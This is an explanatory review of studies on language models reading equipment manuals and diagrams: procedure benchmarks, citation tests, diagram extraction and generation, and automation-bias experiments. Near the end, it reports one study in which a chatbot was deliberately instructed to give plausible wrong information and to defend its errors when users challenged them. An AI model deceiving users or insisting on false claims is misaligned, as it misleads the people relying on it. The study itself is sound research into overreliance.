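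The 93 percent result may be higher than users would see in practice, because Claude wrote the questions from the manual and some of them share its wording. One asks for the figure that shows the weatherstrip with its 0.25-inch notch at the low point of the door. A mechanic who had not seen the page would more likely ask how to fit the door seal.

On 100 of the questions, Ha and colleagues measured how similar GPT-4.1's answers were in meaning to the reference answers. The average was 87 percent. They did not count how many answers were correct, and this kind of score hardly changes when one digit of a torque value is wrong.

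### A real step for the wrong situation

A model can have the right procedure in its input and still give the wrong step when a user reports something the procedure does not cover. Gil de Avalle and colleagues built DiagFlowBench to test how models respond to such reports. They started from 50 troubleshooting and operating flowcharts that a manufacturer uses in its factories, for problems such as a conveyor belt that drifts to one side. Each flowchart has 7 to 60 boxes. The researchers reworded the flowcharts to hide the company's identity, and the company's experts confirmed the logic had not changed.

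Claude Sonnet 4.5 then wrote the lines of an operator who works through a flowchart and reports what they find. Each of the 838 conversations has a second version, which brings the total to 1,676. In the second versions, the operator also says things the flowchart does not cover, in 1,654 turns overall, or about two per conversation. About half of these turns report a symptom for which the flowchart has no branch, 30 percent describe a specific fault the current step does not address, and 20 percent are unrelated questions, such as where to find a safety document.

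The definitions treat a flowchart as a set of steps, V, joined by arrows. Each arrow has a label, which is the observation that leads to the next step. A turn is off-procedure if it matches no label on the arrows leaving the current step, so that no step in V is a correct reply. The model can then do one of three things:

- Fabrication: it names a step that is not in V.
- Forced mapping: it names a step that is in V, although nothing the operator said leads to that step.
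- Correct abstention: it names no step, and instead points out that the procedure does not cover the report, refers the operator to someone else or asks a question.

In one conversation, the operator is at the flowchart step for checking whether parts arriving on the supply conveyor already have a burr (a rough edge left by machining). The operator says they checked and mentions a faint new scoring mark, about 15 mm long, on the guide rail, but does not say whether they found a burr. The flowchart has no branch for scoring. A good reply would ask about the burr and suggest reporting the mark to a supervisor.

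If the model instead replies "Polish the guide rail with fine abrasive paper", and the flowchart contains no such step, the error is called fabrication, and anyone who searches the flowchart will find that the step is missing. If the model replies "Check the alignment of the guide rail", which the flowchart lists for a different fault, the error is called forced mapping. A search finds this step word for word, so a program that checks answers against the source will accept it, and a technician who looks it up will be reassured. To catch the error, the technician has to return to the current step and read the conditions on each branch, which is the work they wanted the model to do.

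Gil de Avalle and colleagues gave ten models the complete flowchart and asked for exactly one next action per turn. They also told the models not to suggest a step if the operator's observation matched nothing in the flowchart. The table shows results for six of the models, in percent, with ordinary turns in the first column and off-procedure turns in the others.

| Model | Right next step | Fabrication | Forced mapping | Correct abstention |
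|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 85.0 | 3.0 | 15.7 | 81.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 84.0 | 2.4 | 25.6 | 72.0 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 75.4 | 5.3 | 36.4 | 58.3 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 76.2 | 2.2 | 43.1 | 54.7 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 79.2 | 8.6 | 51.9 | 39.4 |
| Qwen3 30B | 70.1 | 5.1 | 67.4 | 27.4 |

These six models include those with the highest and lowest rates of both errors. Across all ten models, fabrication ranged from 2.2 to 8.6 percent and forced mapping from 15.7 to 67.4 percent. A low fabrication rate does not show that a model is safe to follow. GPT-OSS 120B had the lowest fabrication rate but gave an inapplicable step on more than 40 percent of off-procedure turns.

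Forced mapping was most common when the operator's report resembled the flowchart's text. For symptoms that had no branch in the flowchart, the rate was between 24 and 78 percent, depending on the model. For unrelated questions, it was at most about 10 percent in nine of the models but 43 percent in Qwen3 30B. Technicians who describe a problem in the manual's vocabulary may therefore get more misleading answers than those who do not.

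Models rarely recovered from a mistake. On the ordinary turn after a fabrication or forced mapping, they named the right next step 1 to 9 percent of the time, compared with 70 to 85 percent in conversations without off-procedure turns. The operator's lines were fixed in advance, so the test may overstate or understate the harm. A real operator might object to the wrong step and return the model to the correct procedure, or might carry out the wrong step.

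The prompt is part of the problem because it calls for a next action on every turn. The researchers tested a version that required the model to choose between suggesting a step and abstaining, using the three models that had abstained most. Forced-mapping rates for these models fell from 16–26 percent to 9–12 percent. A manufacturer setting up a maintenance assistant could make the same change at no cost, but the assistant would still suggest a step that does not apply on about one in ten off-procedure turns.

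The exact rates are uncertain. Another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, classified the replies, and its labels sometimes differed from human reviewers' on whether a vague reply counted as forced mapping. In the worst case, this would change Qwen3 30B's rate by 8.7 percentage points and every other model's by 5.2 or less. The correct response to some turns is also debatable. In one, the flowchart step is to check whether a part is correctly placed on its insert, and the operator says that it is, but that the insert has a crack. A model that moves on to the next step has arguably followed the flowchart, but it has also failed to address a crack that could matter more than the original fault.

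The ten models included none of the newest frontier models as of June 2026, which may abstain more often. But newer models did not always do better in the test. Llama 3.3 70B beat both Llama 4 models, which are larger and newer, so a company would have to test its own model on its own procedures.

### Procedures that span a whole manual

DiagFlowBench supplies one flowchart at a time, but some jobs depend on rules in many parts of a manual. The A320 connector, for example, required 62 sections. Soni, Murtaza and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5 on such jobs in *Tasks over Application Manuals*, using two large rulebooks instead of equipment manuals.

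The first rulebook is the American manual for diagnosis codes, which has a 1,304-page index and a 1,942-page list of codes. In each of 1,000 cases, the model read a hospital patient's discharge summary and had to list every code that applied, about 13 on average. The second is the federal sentencing guidelines. In each of 200 criminal cases, the model had to work out the offense level, a number that helps determine the recommended sentencing range.

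GPT-5 used the manuals in four ways: a single search, repeated searches, a set of browsing tools, and a series of specialized agents that each handled one stage. The best exact-match score was 1 percent for the diagnosis codes and 15.5 percent for the offense levels.

The 1 percent figure understates the model's accuracy, because one wrong code fails the whole list and professional coders sometimes disagree. But the model also scored low when codes were counted individually. With repeated searches, 59 percent of the codes it listed were right, and it found only 37 percent of those it should have listed.

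The offense level is a single number, so its exact-match score is easier to interpret. The model was off by an average of 2.3 to 3.0 levels, depending on the method. Soni and colleagues note that three levels can add tens of months to a sentencing range.

The researchers also examined 50 failed attempts with the browsing tools. In 38, the model lost track of the overall procedure, typically by choosing a wrong entry early and then continuing consistently from there. In seven it stopped too soon, and in five it missed a required rule, such as a mandatory reduction. A mechanic would find an early mistake hard to spot because every later step fits the ones before it.

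### Right answers with the wrong source

A technician can catch many of these errors by opening the page that the model cites, if the citation is right. *CiteVQA* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models cite the right evidence, using 1,897 questions about 711 PDFs. The documents cover seven subject areas and average 41 pages. Each of 20 models received images of the pages and had to answer the question and draw a box around the passage, table or figure that supported its answer.

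To work out which evidence each question required, the researchers hid one item at a time and checked whether a strong model could still answer. A response passed only if it met two conditions:

- A judge model gave the answer at least 4 points out of 5.
- The boxes matched at least 60 percent of the required items, or the judge gave them at least 4 points out of 5 as support for the answer.

| Model | Average answer score (out of 100) | Responses with both answer and source right (%) |
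|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 86.1 | 76.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 87.1 | 59.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 72.3 | 22.5 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 85.9 | 17.5 |

The first column is an average mark and the second a pass rate, so the difference between them is not exactly the share of right answers with wrong sources. GPT-5.4 had the best answers of all 20 models but clearly worse citations than Gemini 3.1 Pro. Ma and colleagues found that boxes on the wrong page or the wrong item accounted for 35 to 52 percent of failures, while boxes in the right place but with imprecise edges accounted for only 1 to 5 percent. The rest were wrong answers.

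Some models may have found the right passage but been unable to give its position. In one example, Qwen3-VL-235B answered correctly, but the boxes it drew enclosed blank areas or cut off part of the evidence. Giving a page number is easier, but many models also got that wrong. According to The Decoder's *AI models often give the right answers*, the Gemini 3 models found the right page in more than 87 percent of cases and Qwen3-VL-235B in just under 58 percent.

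A wrong citation is more dangerous when it leads to a similar table for a different bolt than when it leads to an unrelated page, because the technician may find the same wrong value in the table and take it as confirmation.

When Ma and colleagues gave four Qwen models only the pages that contained the evidence, the models' answer scores rose by 2 to 5 points. For questions that came with several documents, only one of them relevant, removing the others raised scores by 5 to 13 points. A mechanic who knows which chapter covers the job will probably get a better answer by attaching only that chapter.

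### Returning the manual's own words

Some developers of retrieval systems try to avoid invented instructions by showing users unchanged passages from the manual. VerbatimRAG, an open-source program, for example, searches a collection for relevant passages, uses a model to mark the parts that answer the question, and shows the user only those parts.

*SEBRAG* (Signé, Belkacem and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to the maintenance manual of a light aircraft, the WT9 Dynamic. The software numbers every word in the retrieved passages. The model then gives a document name and the positions of the first and last words to show, instead of writing an answer. If a user asks what the aircraft is used for, the model should give words 149 to 153, and the software then prints "sporting, recreation and tourist flying". In a test with 100 questions, this method controlled hallucination better than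 ordinary retrieval. The researchers acknowledge that the model can still give the wrong positions.

Extraction, like any method in which a program does the copying, rules out invented instructions and altered values, but it reproduces any errors in the text version of the manual. *ACL-Verbatim* (Recski, Tóth and colleagues, 2026) applied VerbatimRAG to more than 114,000 research papers, and the software that converted the PDFs to text replaced figures and some formulas with placeholders. Converting a manual this way would lose its wiring diagrams.

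The model can also choose the wrong passage. Recski and colleagues, who include VerbatimRAG's developers, tested this part of the system on 20 questions with five passages each. They had marked by hand the words that answered each question, and 53 of the 100 passages contained none. They then measured precision, the share of the words a model selected that were relevant, and recall, here meaning the share of the relevant words that it selected. A single score combines the two:

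F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

When prompted to select whole paragraphs, Mistral Small, a general language model, found 73 percent of the relevant words, but only 34 percent of what it selected was relevant. A much smaller model trained for the task found 45 percent of the relevant words, and 65 percent of what it selected was relevant. Its F1 score, which combines these two measures, was 54 percent, the highest in the test. The best general model, GLM-5, scored 49 percent. The models should have returned nothing for 53 passages. Mistral Small returned nothing for 35, and the smaller model returned nothing for 60.

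In a manual, low precision could mean showing a real torque value for the wrong bolt, and low recall could mean leaving out a caution. Questions about manuals may be easier, though, because a request for a torque value has one clear answer. The test was small, and the researchers say their choice of relevant words was partly subjective.

A stricter design shows no extracted answer. According to *A Compliance-Preserving Retrieval System for Aircraft MRO Task Search* (Jo, 2026), aviation regulations require technicians to read the certified manual itself, even if a model's version means the same. Jo's system therefore uses a language model only to rank the titles of maintenance tasks. The technician can preview the listed tasks, then opens the chosen one in the airline's official viewer.

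Jo tested the system on 8,229 tasks for the Boeing 737, using about 49,600 queries that GPT-4o wrote, some with deliberate typos. With Llama 3.3 70B as the ranking model, the right task came first for 79 percent of queries and was in the top five for 92 percent. The system often failed on tasks with almost identical titles, such as cleaning tasks for different stages of maintenance.

Ten licensed technicians also made 197 searches with the system and found the right task among the first ten results 91 percent of the time, in an average of 18 seconds. The experienced technicians estimated that their usual method took more than six minutes. But the participants knew the official title of each task before they searched, so they could recognize it in the list. A technician who starts from a symptom has to decide which of several similar titles applies.

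None of these methods ensures that the text comes from the right edition. Jo's system reduces this risk because the technician reads the procedure in the official viewer, which the airline can keep up to date. Someone who uploads an old PDF to a chatbot lacks this protection. Developers could store the revision and equipment model with every passage, ask users which machine they are working on, and search only the matching passages.

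It is harder to rule out a step meant for a different situation. Extraction could make forced mapping more convincing, because the inapplicable step would appear in the manual's exact words. Gil de Avalle and colleagues recommend a separate check that compares what the user reported with the current step and the branches leading out of it. A simpler safeguard would be to show the condition along with the step. For example, if the screen shows "If incoming parts have a burr, stop the supply conveyor", an operator who has seen no burr can tell that the step doesn't apply.

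## Tests of whether models can read and redraw technical diagrams

A diagram often holds information that the text around it lacks, such as which terminal a wire runs to or where a washer sits on a shaft. Users may want a model to answer questions about the diagram or draw a cleaner copy. The best models now find nearly all the parts in a diagram but still miss or invent many of the connections. Image generators can draw a professional-looking figure with arrows in the wrong places.

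### Checking a diagram as a graph

Researchers compare diagrams by turning each one into a graph, which lists the parts (nodes) and the connections between them (edges). Two drawings of a circuit can look completely different and still have the same graph, which means they have the same topology. Comparing the drawings pixel by pixel would penalize a correct copy for moving the battery to the other side of the page, and a missing wire would barely affect the result. Comparing only the labels would accept any correctly labeled drawing, even if the connections were wrong.

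The wiring figure for the made-up pump has five nodes and six edges. Suppose a model lists all five parts correctly but gets some of the connections wrong:

| Connection | In the manual | In the model's list |
|---|---|---|
| Battery to fuse | Yes | Missing |
| Fuse to switch | Yes | Missing |
| Battery to switch | No | Invented |
| Switch to motor | Yes | Yes |
| Switch to lamp | Yes | Yes |
| Motor to battery | Yes | Yes |
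| Lamp to battery | Yes | Yes |

The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, can be written in terms of these counts:

F1 = 2C / (2C + M + I),

where C is the number of correct items, M the number missing and I the number invented. Node F1 applies the formula to parts and edge F1 applies it to connections. Here node F1 is a perfect 1, because the model found all five parts and invented none. Edge F1 is 8 / (8 + 2 + 1), or 0.73. Anyone who wired the pump from this list would have a fuse left over and a motor with no protection. If the model had also left the fuse off its list of parts, node F1 would drop to 0.89 and edge F1 would stay the same.

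Edge F1 weights every wire equally. A model would score 0.91 whether its only mistake was omitting the wire from the switch to the lamp, which would keep the lamp from lighting, or the wire from the battery to the fuse, which would stop the whole circuit from working. A graph with one node per part also can't show which terminal a wire connects to. A relay, for example, has separate terminals for its coil and its contacts, so a test of real wiring diagrams would need a node for each terminal. A model may also silently correct labels as it reads them, so a full evaluation has to combine the graph score with a text score.

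### Parts are easy, connections are hard

*Knossos and Ariadne* (Guo, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents Knossos, a collection of 19,200 diagrams of circuits, computer networks, workflows, food webs, natural processes and route maps. A program chose the parts and connections of each diagram before drawing it, so the correct graph is known exactly. The circuit diagrams show labelled components, such as batteries, fuses, relays and motors, joined by lines.

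The researchers set aside 1,200 of the diagrams for testing. Each model received an image and had to list every part and connection in one response. The table gives F1 scores in percent for four of the models.

| Model | Parts, all diagrams | Connections, all diagrams | Parts, circuits | Connections, circuits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 96.8 | 81.1 | 88.9 | 77.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 97.4 | 70.4 | 90.5 | 56.9 |
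| Qwen3-VL-32B | 96.3 | 54.7 | 87.8 | 36.7 |
| GPT-4o | 96.6 | 41.2 | 89.2 | 30.5 |

GPT-4o, a model from 2024, found parts about as well as the newest models tested. Almost all the progress since then has been in tracing connections, where the score of OpenAI's models has nearly doubled. Models newer than GPT-5.6 may well do better.

For a diagram with 40 wires, a score of 81 percent with equal precision and recall means that the model gets about 32 wires right, misses about eight and adds about eight that aren't in the diagram. At GPT-5.6's score for circuits, it would miss about nine and add about nine. A mechanic using such a list to trace a fault would have roughly a one in four chance of being misled by any given wire on it.

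Even this may be optimistic for a 40-wire diagram, because the largest circuits in Knossos have 35 connections and accuracy falls as diagrams become more complex. GPT-5.6 scored 94.4 percent for connections on simple diagrams, 84.9 on medium ones and 76.8 on difficult ones. The difficult diagrams have more parts packed together and more crossing lines, so it is harder to trace a line to the correct end. The score also fell from 86.0 to 82.1 percent when several lines ran between the same two parts.

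GPT-5.6's main difficulty was finding both ends of a line. Once it had found a connection, it rarely mistook its type. In the circuits, a legend shows which lines carry power, ground or a signal. When the scoring also required the correct type, GPT-5.6's score for circuits fell only from 77.0 to 76.6 percent.

One scoring rule may understate how well some models read diagrams. Guo and colleagues count a line without an arrowhead as two edges, one in each direction. A model that found every such line but listed each only once would have 100 percent precision but 50 percent recall, for an F1 score of 67 percent. The rule may partly explain why Claude Opus 5 scored 96.5 percent for connections in diagrams of natural processes but 51.1 percent in diagrams of computer networks, where most lines have no arrowheads. GPT-5.6 scored 91.0 percent on the same network diagrams.

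Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model, scored 46.1 percent for connections before training and 80.0 percent after it was trained on the other 18,000 diagrams to list everything at once. Guo and colleagues then trained a version called Ariadne, which lists the parts first and then looks for the connections that start from about three parts at a time. It scored 91.6 percent, which in a 40-wire diagram would still mean about three missing wires and three invented ones. Working in stages lowered GPT-5.6's score from 81.1 to 77.1 percent, so users of a strong model have little reason to expect a gain from asking for the parts first.

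### Real diagrams

Synthetic diagrams follow a limited set of patterns, and a model trained on them can become too specialized. Guo and colleagues also ran the models on 162 real diagrams from an earlier collection, TopoBench-180, whose graphs people had checked. These are the scores for connections, in percent:

| Model | 54 "web-style" diagrams | 108 network diagrams |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 80.3 | 68.7 |
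| Claude Opus 5 | 81.2 | 51.8 |
| Ariadne (based on Qwen3-VL-8B) | 68.6 | 53.2 |

Ariadne lost its lead, partly because it missed or misnamed more parts. When the researchers gave it the correct parts list, its average score for connections rose from 60.9 to 78.2 percent, still more than 20 points short of perfect. A user who has the parts list might therefore get a better answer by supplying it with the drawing.

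A computer network diagram differs from a vehicle's wiring diagram, which may have hundreds of wires, connector codes and references to other sheets.

### Figures from military service manuals

Kumar and colleagues collected 2,056 figures from ten US military manuals for trucks, aircraft engines and a barge crane. Most of the figures show how parts fit together. The numbers in each figure refer to a parts table elsewhere in the manual.

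In the main task, four models each received 494 of the figures, one at a time, and had to list every numbered item with its part number, description and quantity. Each model did the task with a plain prompt and with one that told it to work in steps. The table gives each model's better recall, which is the share of the item numbers in the parts table that the model listed. It also gives the overlap between the model's descriptions and the manual's, where 1 means identical words and a missed item counts as 0.

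| Model | Recall of item numbers | Overlap of descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.87 | 0.18 |
| Qwen3-VL 32B | 0.87 | 0.09 |
| GPT-5.2 Chat | 0.82 | 0.13 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.81 | 0.06 |

With the plain prompt, GPT-5.2 Chat's recall was only 0.61 because it often gave incomplete lists for large figures. Some lists stopped after 10 or 15 items when the figure had more than 30.

The models scored low on descriptions because the parts table was not in the image. They received a drawing with numbers on it and had to supply names and part numbers that appeared only on another page. The prompt required every field and did not mention leaving one blank. A model can recognize a common part such as a nut from its shape, but it cannot read "NUT, SELF-LOCKING, HE" or a part number from the drawing.

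Kumar and colleagues interpret the low word overlap mainly as paraphrase, noting that a measure of similarity in meaning gave higher scores. But the best average on that measure was only 0.36, where 1 means identical meaning, or about 0.42 if the missed items are left out. That is low for a set of correct paraphrases, and many of the descriptions may have been wrong guesses.

The researchers could have used the task to measure how often models invent part numbers, but they scored only the descriptions. A mechanic creates the same situation by photographing an exploded view without its table and asking what to order. The model could pair a correct item number with an invented part number.

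Recall can also mislead because it does not penalize invented rows. About three quarters of the figures in the collection have 30 items or fewer. If the numbering starts at 1 and has no gaps, a program could get perfect recall on all of these by listing the numbers 1 to 30 without looking at the drawing. Nothing suggests that the models did this, but recall scores would not reveal it. Recall also does not fall when a model attaches the right name to the wrong number. Kumar and colleagues saw this error most often where the lines from numbers to parts were dense and overlapping.

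Wiring and electrical diagrams had the lowest recall of the six types of figure, averaging 0.62, compared with 0.79 to 0.84 for the two most common types. Kumar and colleagues suggest that wiring diagrams often lack the usual item numbers, so a model has to read bundle labels and connector codes instead. Only 26 of the 494 figures were wiring or electrical diagrams. Neither this study nor the one by Guo and colleagues measured how well models trace wires in a real equipment manual.

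A smaller task gave each model a figure and its parts tables in a single image. An expert wrote 60 questions about 12 figures. For some, the models had to give a part number, and for others they had to identify the hardware a mechanic would have to replace during a job. Other models graded the answers from 1 to 5, and the averages were between 2.6 and 3.2. The models usually found the relevant part of the figure but got quantities or part designations wrong. The grades are only a rough guide, since they agreed moderately with an expert's on a sample of 15 answers, but the models were clearly not reliable even with the tables in view.

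### Redrawing a diagram as code

A model can redraw a diagram by writing code that ordinary software turns into a picture. In Mermaid, a simple language for diagrams, the pump's wiring figure looks like this:

```
graph LR
  battery --- fuse
  fuse --- switch
  switch --- motor
  switch --- lamp
  motor --- battery
  lamp --- battery
```

An engineer can check these six connections against the manual in a minute and correct a wrong one by editing a word. A program can convert them into a graph and compute edge F1. Vector formats such as SVG, which store shapes and lines as text, share some of these advantages. A pixel image contains no list of connections, so a person or another model has to read the connections from the image before anyone can check them.

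*OmniDiagram* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models convert an image of a diagram into Mermaid, PlantUML or LaTeX code. Most of the test diagrams were flowcharts and similar figures that a language model had helped to generate. The table gives the share of the code that ran and GPT-4.1's score for how well the resulting picture matched the original.

| Model | Code that ran (%) | Visual match (out of 100) |
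|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 62.0 | 32.7 |
| GPT-5-mini | 77.6 | 62.8 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 82.4 | 73.6 |
| OmniDiagram 7B | 94.3 | 75.5 |

Yang and colleagues made OmniDiagram 7B by further training Qwen2.5-VL-7B, first on examples of correct code. They then had it write several versions of the code for each diagram and drew each one. Another model answered prepared yes-or-no questions about each picture, and versions with better answers earned a higher reward. Most of the improvement came from the examples, which alone raised the visual match to 74.1.

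Code that runs but leaves out a connection is dangerous because the resulting diagram looks complete. Code that does not run only inconveniences the user, who gets an error instead of a figure. The visual score does not measure how often connections were missing or invented, because GPT-4.1 rated the pictures and nobody counted these errors. GPT-5-mini and Gemini-3-Flash are small, fast models, and their developers' strongest models would probably have scored higher.

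Storing a diagram as a graph also makes it safer to edit. Sivertsen, Singh and Davis (2026), in *SAGE*, built an editor in which a language model interprets the user's request and the software stores the diagram as nodes and edges. In a test on a diagram of a computer cluster, the editor first rebuilt the diagram from a written description, with a somewhat different layout. On request, it then correctly renamed a component, added two new ones, and inserted another into an existing connection, leaving the remaining connections unchanged.

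For comparison, Sivertsen and colleagues used an image model to make two similar changes to a picture of the same diagram. Both changes appeared, but the layout shifted slightly, the lettering changed and some areas looked worse. The comparison covered only one diagram, and some edits in the graph-based editor still depend on a language model rewriting the file. Still, the results suggest that a manufacturer should not update a wiring figure by repeatedly editing a picture of it.

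### Faults in diagrams made of pixels

Garbled labels are the easiest fault to see. In *Can AI Draw Science?*, Chen (2026) asked three systems to draw eight scientific figures from written descriptions. In a diagram of a cell-signaling pathway, Qwen-Image wrote "mTJRC1" and "mTERC1" instead of "mTORC1". Ideogram v3 returned a decorative picture with no labels at all. Chen also lists invented parts and reversed relations, such as an arrow that shows one protein activating another when it should show inhibition. Chen did not count how often each fault occurred.

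SciDraw AI, a scientific illustration product, got the highest scores on SciDraw-Bench. The result deserves caution because the test shares the product's name, covers only 16 images per system and has not yet been checked by human raters. Its text scoring is also lenient. A label counts as found if fewer than 30 percent of its characters are wrong, so "mTJRC1" passes as "mTORC1", and part number 40-118-A would pass as 40-118-B. Even so, no system scored above 0.74 out of 1 for text, and text was SciDraw AI's lowest score.

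Better image models write labels more cleanly, which leaves wrong connections as the main problem. *PaperBanana* (Zhu, Meng and colleagues, 2026) had models draw 292 method diagrams from recent AI papers, using each paper's description and caption. Another model compared each result with the published figure, scoring the generated figure 100 if it was better, 50 for a tie and 0 if it was worse. An average of 50 therefore means the generated figures were level with the human versions.

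| System | Faithfulness | Appearance |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Image-1.5 | 4.5 | 37.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Image | 43.0 | 65.5 |
| PaperBanana, using Gemini 3 Pro Image | 45.8 | 72.1 |

PaperBanana adds several steps around an image model, Gemini 3 Pro Image (which the study calls Nano-Banana-Pro). It looks up example figures, writes a plan, polishes the style, and reviews and redraws the picture three times. The results were usually more attractive than the human-made figures but slightly less faithful. The most common errors were lines that started or ended in the wrong place and arrows that pointed the wrong way. The model that reviewed the drafts often missed these errors.

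Before any rounds of criticism, polishing the style lowered the figures' faithfulness from 39.2 to 30.7 points, because it sometimes removed technical details. A model asked to make a manual's figure look more modern could drop a connection or a note in the same way. Zhu and colleagues also tested statistical plots and found that the image model invented numbers or repeated elements when the data were dense. Plots made with code were more accurate but less attractive.

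*SciDiagBench* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested four systems on 110 scientific diagrams of 11 types. All four used GPT-5.4 to read the source paper and Gemini 3 Pro Image as the default image model. A score of 0.5 again means level with the human-made figure. PaperBanana averaged 0.53, and a simple system that wrote one description and drew it averaged 0.50. All four systems scored higher for the layout of their figures than for the correctness of their logic.

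AutoFigure had the lowest average of the four, 0.20, although it plans each figure in SVG before producing the final picture. Of its 110 diagrams, 98 had severe defects such as missing characters or overlapping text. Using code at some stage therefore does not guarantee a good figure, and the advantage of code is lost if the user receives only a picture.

Wang and colleagues excluded mechanical drawings made with design software because they considered such software better suited to producing them. Their results therefore do not cover exploded views or dimensioned drawings, which are common in manuals.

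### Nearly right is rarely fully right

A diagram can have most of its details right and still be unusable. In *Towards Physics-Faithful Generation of Scientific Diagrams*, Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026) had models draw 1,283 physics diagrams from written prompts. For each diagram, they prepared yes-or-no questions about its objects, forces, directions and values, ranging from about a dozen questions for simple diagrams to more than a hundred for complex ones. GPT-4o answered the questions by looking at the generated picture.

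The best existing model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, got 70.0 percent of the details right, and GPT-Image-1 got 68.3 percent. Princigram, which the researchers trained on detailed descriptions of physics diagrams, got 75.7 percent. But in five of the six subjects, no model produced a diagram that passed every question. In the sixth, electromagnetism, which includes circuits, only 0.31 percent of the best model's diagrams did.

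Most of the difference comes from compounding errors. If a model gets each detail right 70 percent of the time and errors are independent, a diagram with 20 details is perfect less than once in a thousand attempts. The strict score also depends on GPT-4o, which judged the diagrams. If it misread 2 percent of the details, a flawless diagram judged on 50 questions would pass 36 percent of the time, so the true share of perfect diagrams could be higher than the scores suggest. When the researchers allowed up to 10 percent of the answers to be wrong, Gemini 2.5 Flash Image passed 14.5 percent of the time in electromagnetism and Princigram 25.6 percent.

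Circuits were among the harder subjects in a separate exam-style test that gave partial credit. ByteDance's Seedream 4.0 earned 36.8 percent of the credit for circuits and 66.2 percent for optics. Zhang and colleagues also give an example of a model that described a physical scene correctly and then drew it incorrectly, so a correct explanation in a chat doesn't prove that the figure beside it is right.

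Using another model to check the diagram is also unreliable. Wang and colleagues had GPT-5.4 judge AutoFigure's output, and it failed to identify the defects in 52 of the 98 badly flawed diagrams. In 39 of those 52, it explained the defects away and gave a high score. Gemini 3.1 Pro was stricter and agreed much more closely with human raters. For a wiring diagram, a person still has to compare each connection with the source.

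### Whether newer image models do better

Newer image models probably make fewer of these errors, but the studies don't directly measure the improvement. The physics study used models from 2025, including GPT-Image-1, Gemini 2.5 Flash Image and Seedream 4.0. The strongest image model in the main results of the other studies was Gemini 3 Pro Image, from late 2025. None of those results cover GPT-Image-2, which OpenAI has since released.

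Gemini 2.5 Flash Image produced almost no flawless physics diagrams, while systems using Gemini 3 Pro Image roughly matched human figures in SciDiagBench. The tests differ too much for these results to show how quickly models are improving. The physics test checked every detail, while SciDiagBench rated overall quality against a human figure, so a diagram could match the human figure overall and still contain a reversed arrow.

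### Drawing a manual's figure from memory

None of these studies tested whether a model can redraw a figure from an equipment manual without seeing the figure. The studies of diagram reading gave models the image, and the studies of image generation gave them a paper or a written description.

The closest evidence comes from how Wang and colleagues chose their diagrams. They removed any figure that a system reproduced suspiciously closely in a trial run, in case the model had seen it in training. An image model may therefore be able to reproduce some published figures. But the system had the paper's text during the trial, so a close match would not prove that it had memorized the figure.

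An image model would learn few of the details in most manuals' diagrams from its training data. Zhang and colleagues point out that captions in web training data are short, such as "a diagram of a pendulum", and leave out the details that make a diagram correct. A model trained on a wiring diagram captioned "wiring diagram for a pickup truck" can learn what such diagrams look like without learning where each wire goes, just as a language model can learn the wording of a torque instruction without learning the torque value.

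Users can run into this problem without realizing it, because some services discard the images in an uploaded manual. A wiring diagram drawn without those images could have the right components, neat labels and standard symbols, but connections that don't match any real machine. Software with access to the original page can avoid this by showing the manual's own figure.

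## Experiments on people who receive wrong instructions

A wrong torque value in a chatbot's answer does harm only if someone acts on it. Automation bias makes people more likely to do so. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines this bias as the tendency to rely too much on automated output while discounting contradictory information.

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. A mechanic may follow wrong advice, for example by tightening bolts to a chatbot's incorrect figure of 35 N·m even though the manual is on the bench. A mechanic may also miss a problem that the aid did not flag, for example by assuming a work card is complete because a chatbot checked it and did not mention that the battery warning is missing. Experiments with chatbots seem mostly to measure how often people follow wrong advice.

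People also reject correct advice. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), participants made an identification, saw an AI's suggestion and could then change their answer. Members of the public switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 9.0 percent of cases, and cadets at the US Military Academy did so in 3.9 percent. Both groups rejected correct advice significantly more often than they accepted wrong advice. The cadets' training seems to have protected them against wrong advice without making them more willing to accept correct advice.

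### Errors planted in a chatbot's answers

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, recruited 77 people at two universities, with an average age of 22. The participants used a chatbot based on GPT-4 that the researchers had instructed to give plausible but wrong information. They had 15 minutes for each piece of work:

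- Ranking: they ranked 15 items by their importance for survival on the moon or in a desert, both with and without the chatbot. The chatbot gave a wrong ranking and invented reasons for it.
- Summary: they summarized a 700-word article about sneezing. The chatbot's version contained 11 altered facts, such as that sneezing flushes out "cells" instead of "particulates".
- Trip: they planned a visit to Copenhagen and could search the web. The chatbot's suggestions contained 20 errors, including wrong admission prices and places that are not in the city.

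If a participant challenged an error, the chatbot defended it.

In the ranking task, participants did significantly worse with the chatbot than without it. For the summary and trip tasks, the paper reports the distribution of participants' scores but not the average share of planted errors that reached the final work, so readers can't tell from it how often a user would pass on a wrong value.

The study shows how people worked when they kept few errors. The researchers recorded every click, scroll, keystroke and paste, and a program grouped similar stretches of activity. They then looked for groups whose members had kept unusually few or many errors.

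| Task | People who kept few errors | People who kept many errors |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking | Read the chatbot's answer, then ranked the items on their own | Went back to the chatbot for each item |
| Summary | Read the article first and edited specific words | Pasted in a long block of text near the end |
| Trip | Read the task first, pasted one to three times a minute and sometimes edited the text | Pasted five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs, without editing |

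Some people had doubts and still accepted the wrong answer. In the ranking task, nine participants paused and questioned the chatbot, with questions such as how something could work on the moon without air. One participant reported arguing with the chatbot until "it convinced me". A mechanic who doubts a torque value and asks "Are you sure?" may likewise get only a longer defense of the same error, but the doubt is useful if the mechanic then checks the manual.

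These are correlations, and the time limit may explain some of them, since people in a hurry paste more and check less. The researchers also told participants to use the chatbot, and it changed its answers less readily than many real chatbots do.

### Checking a value against a table

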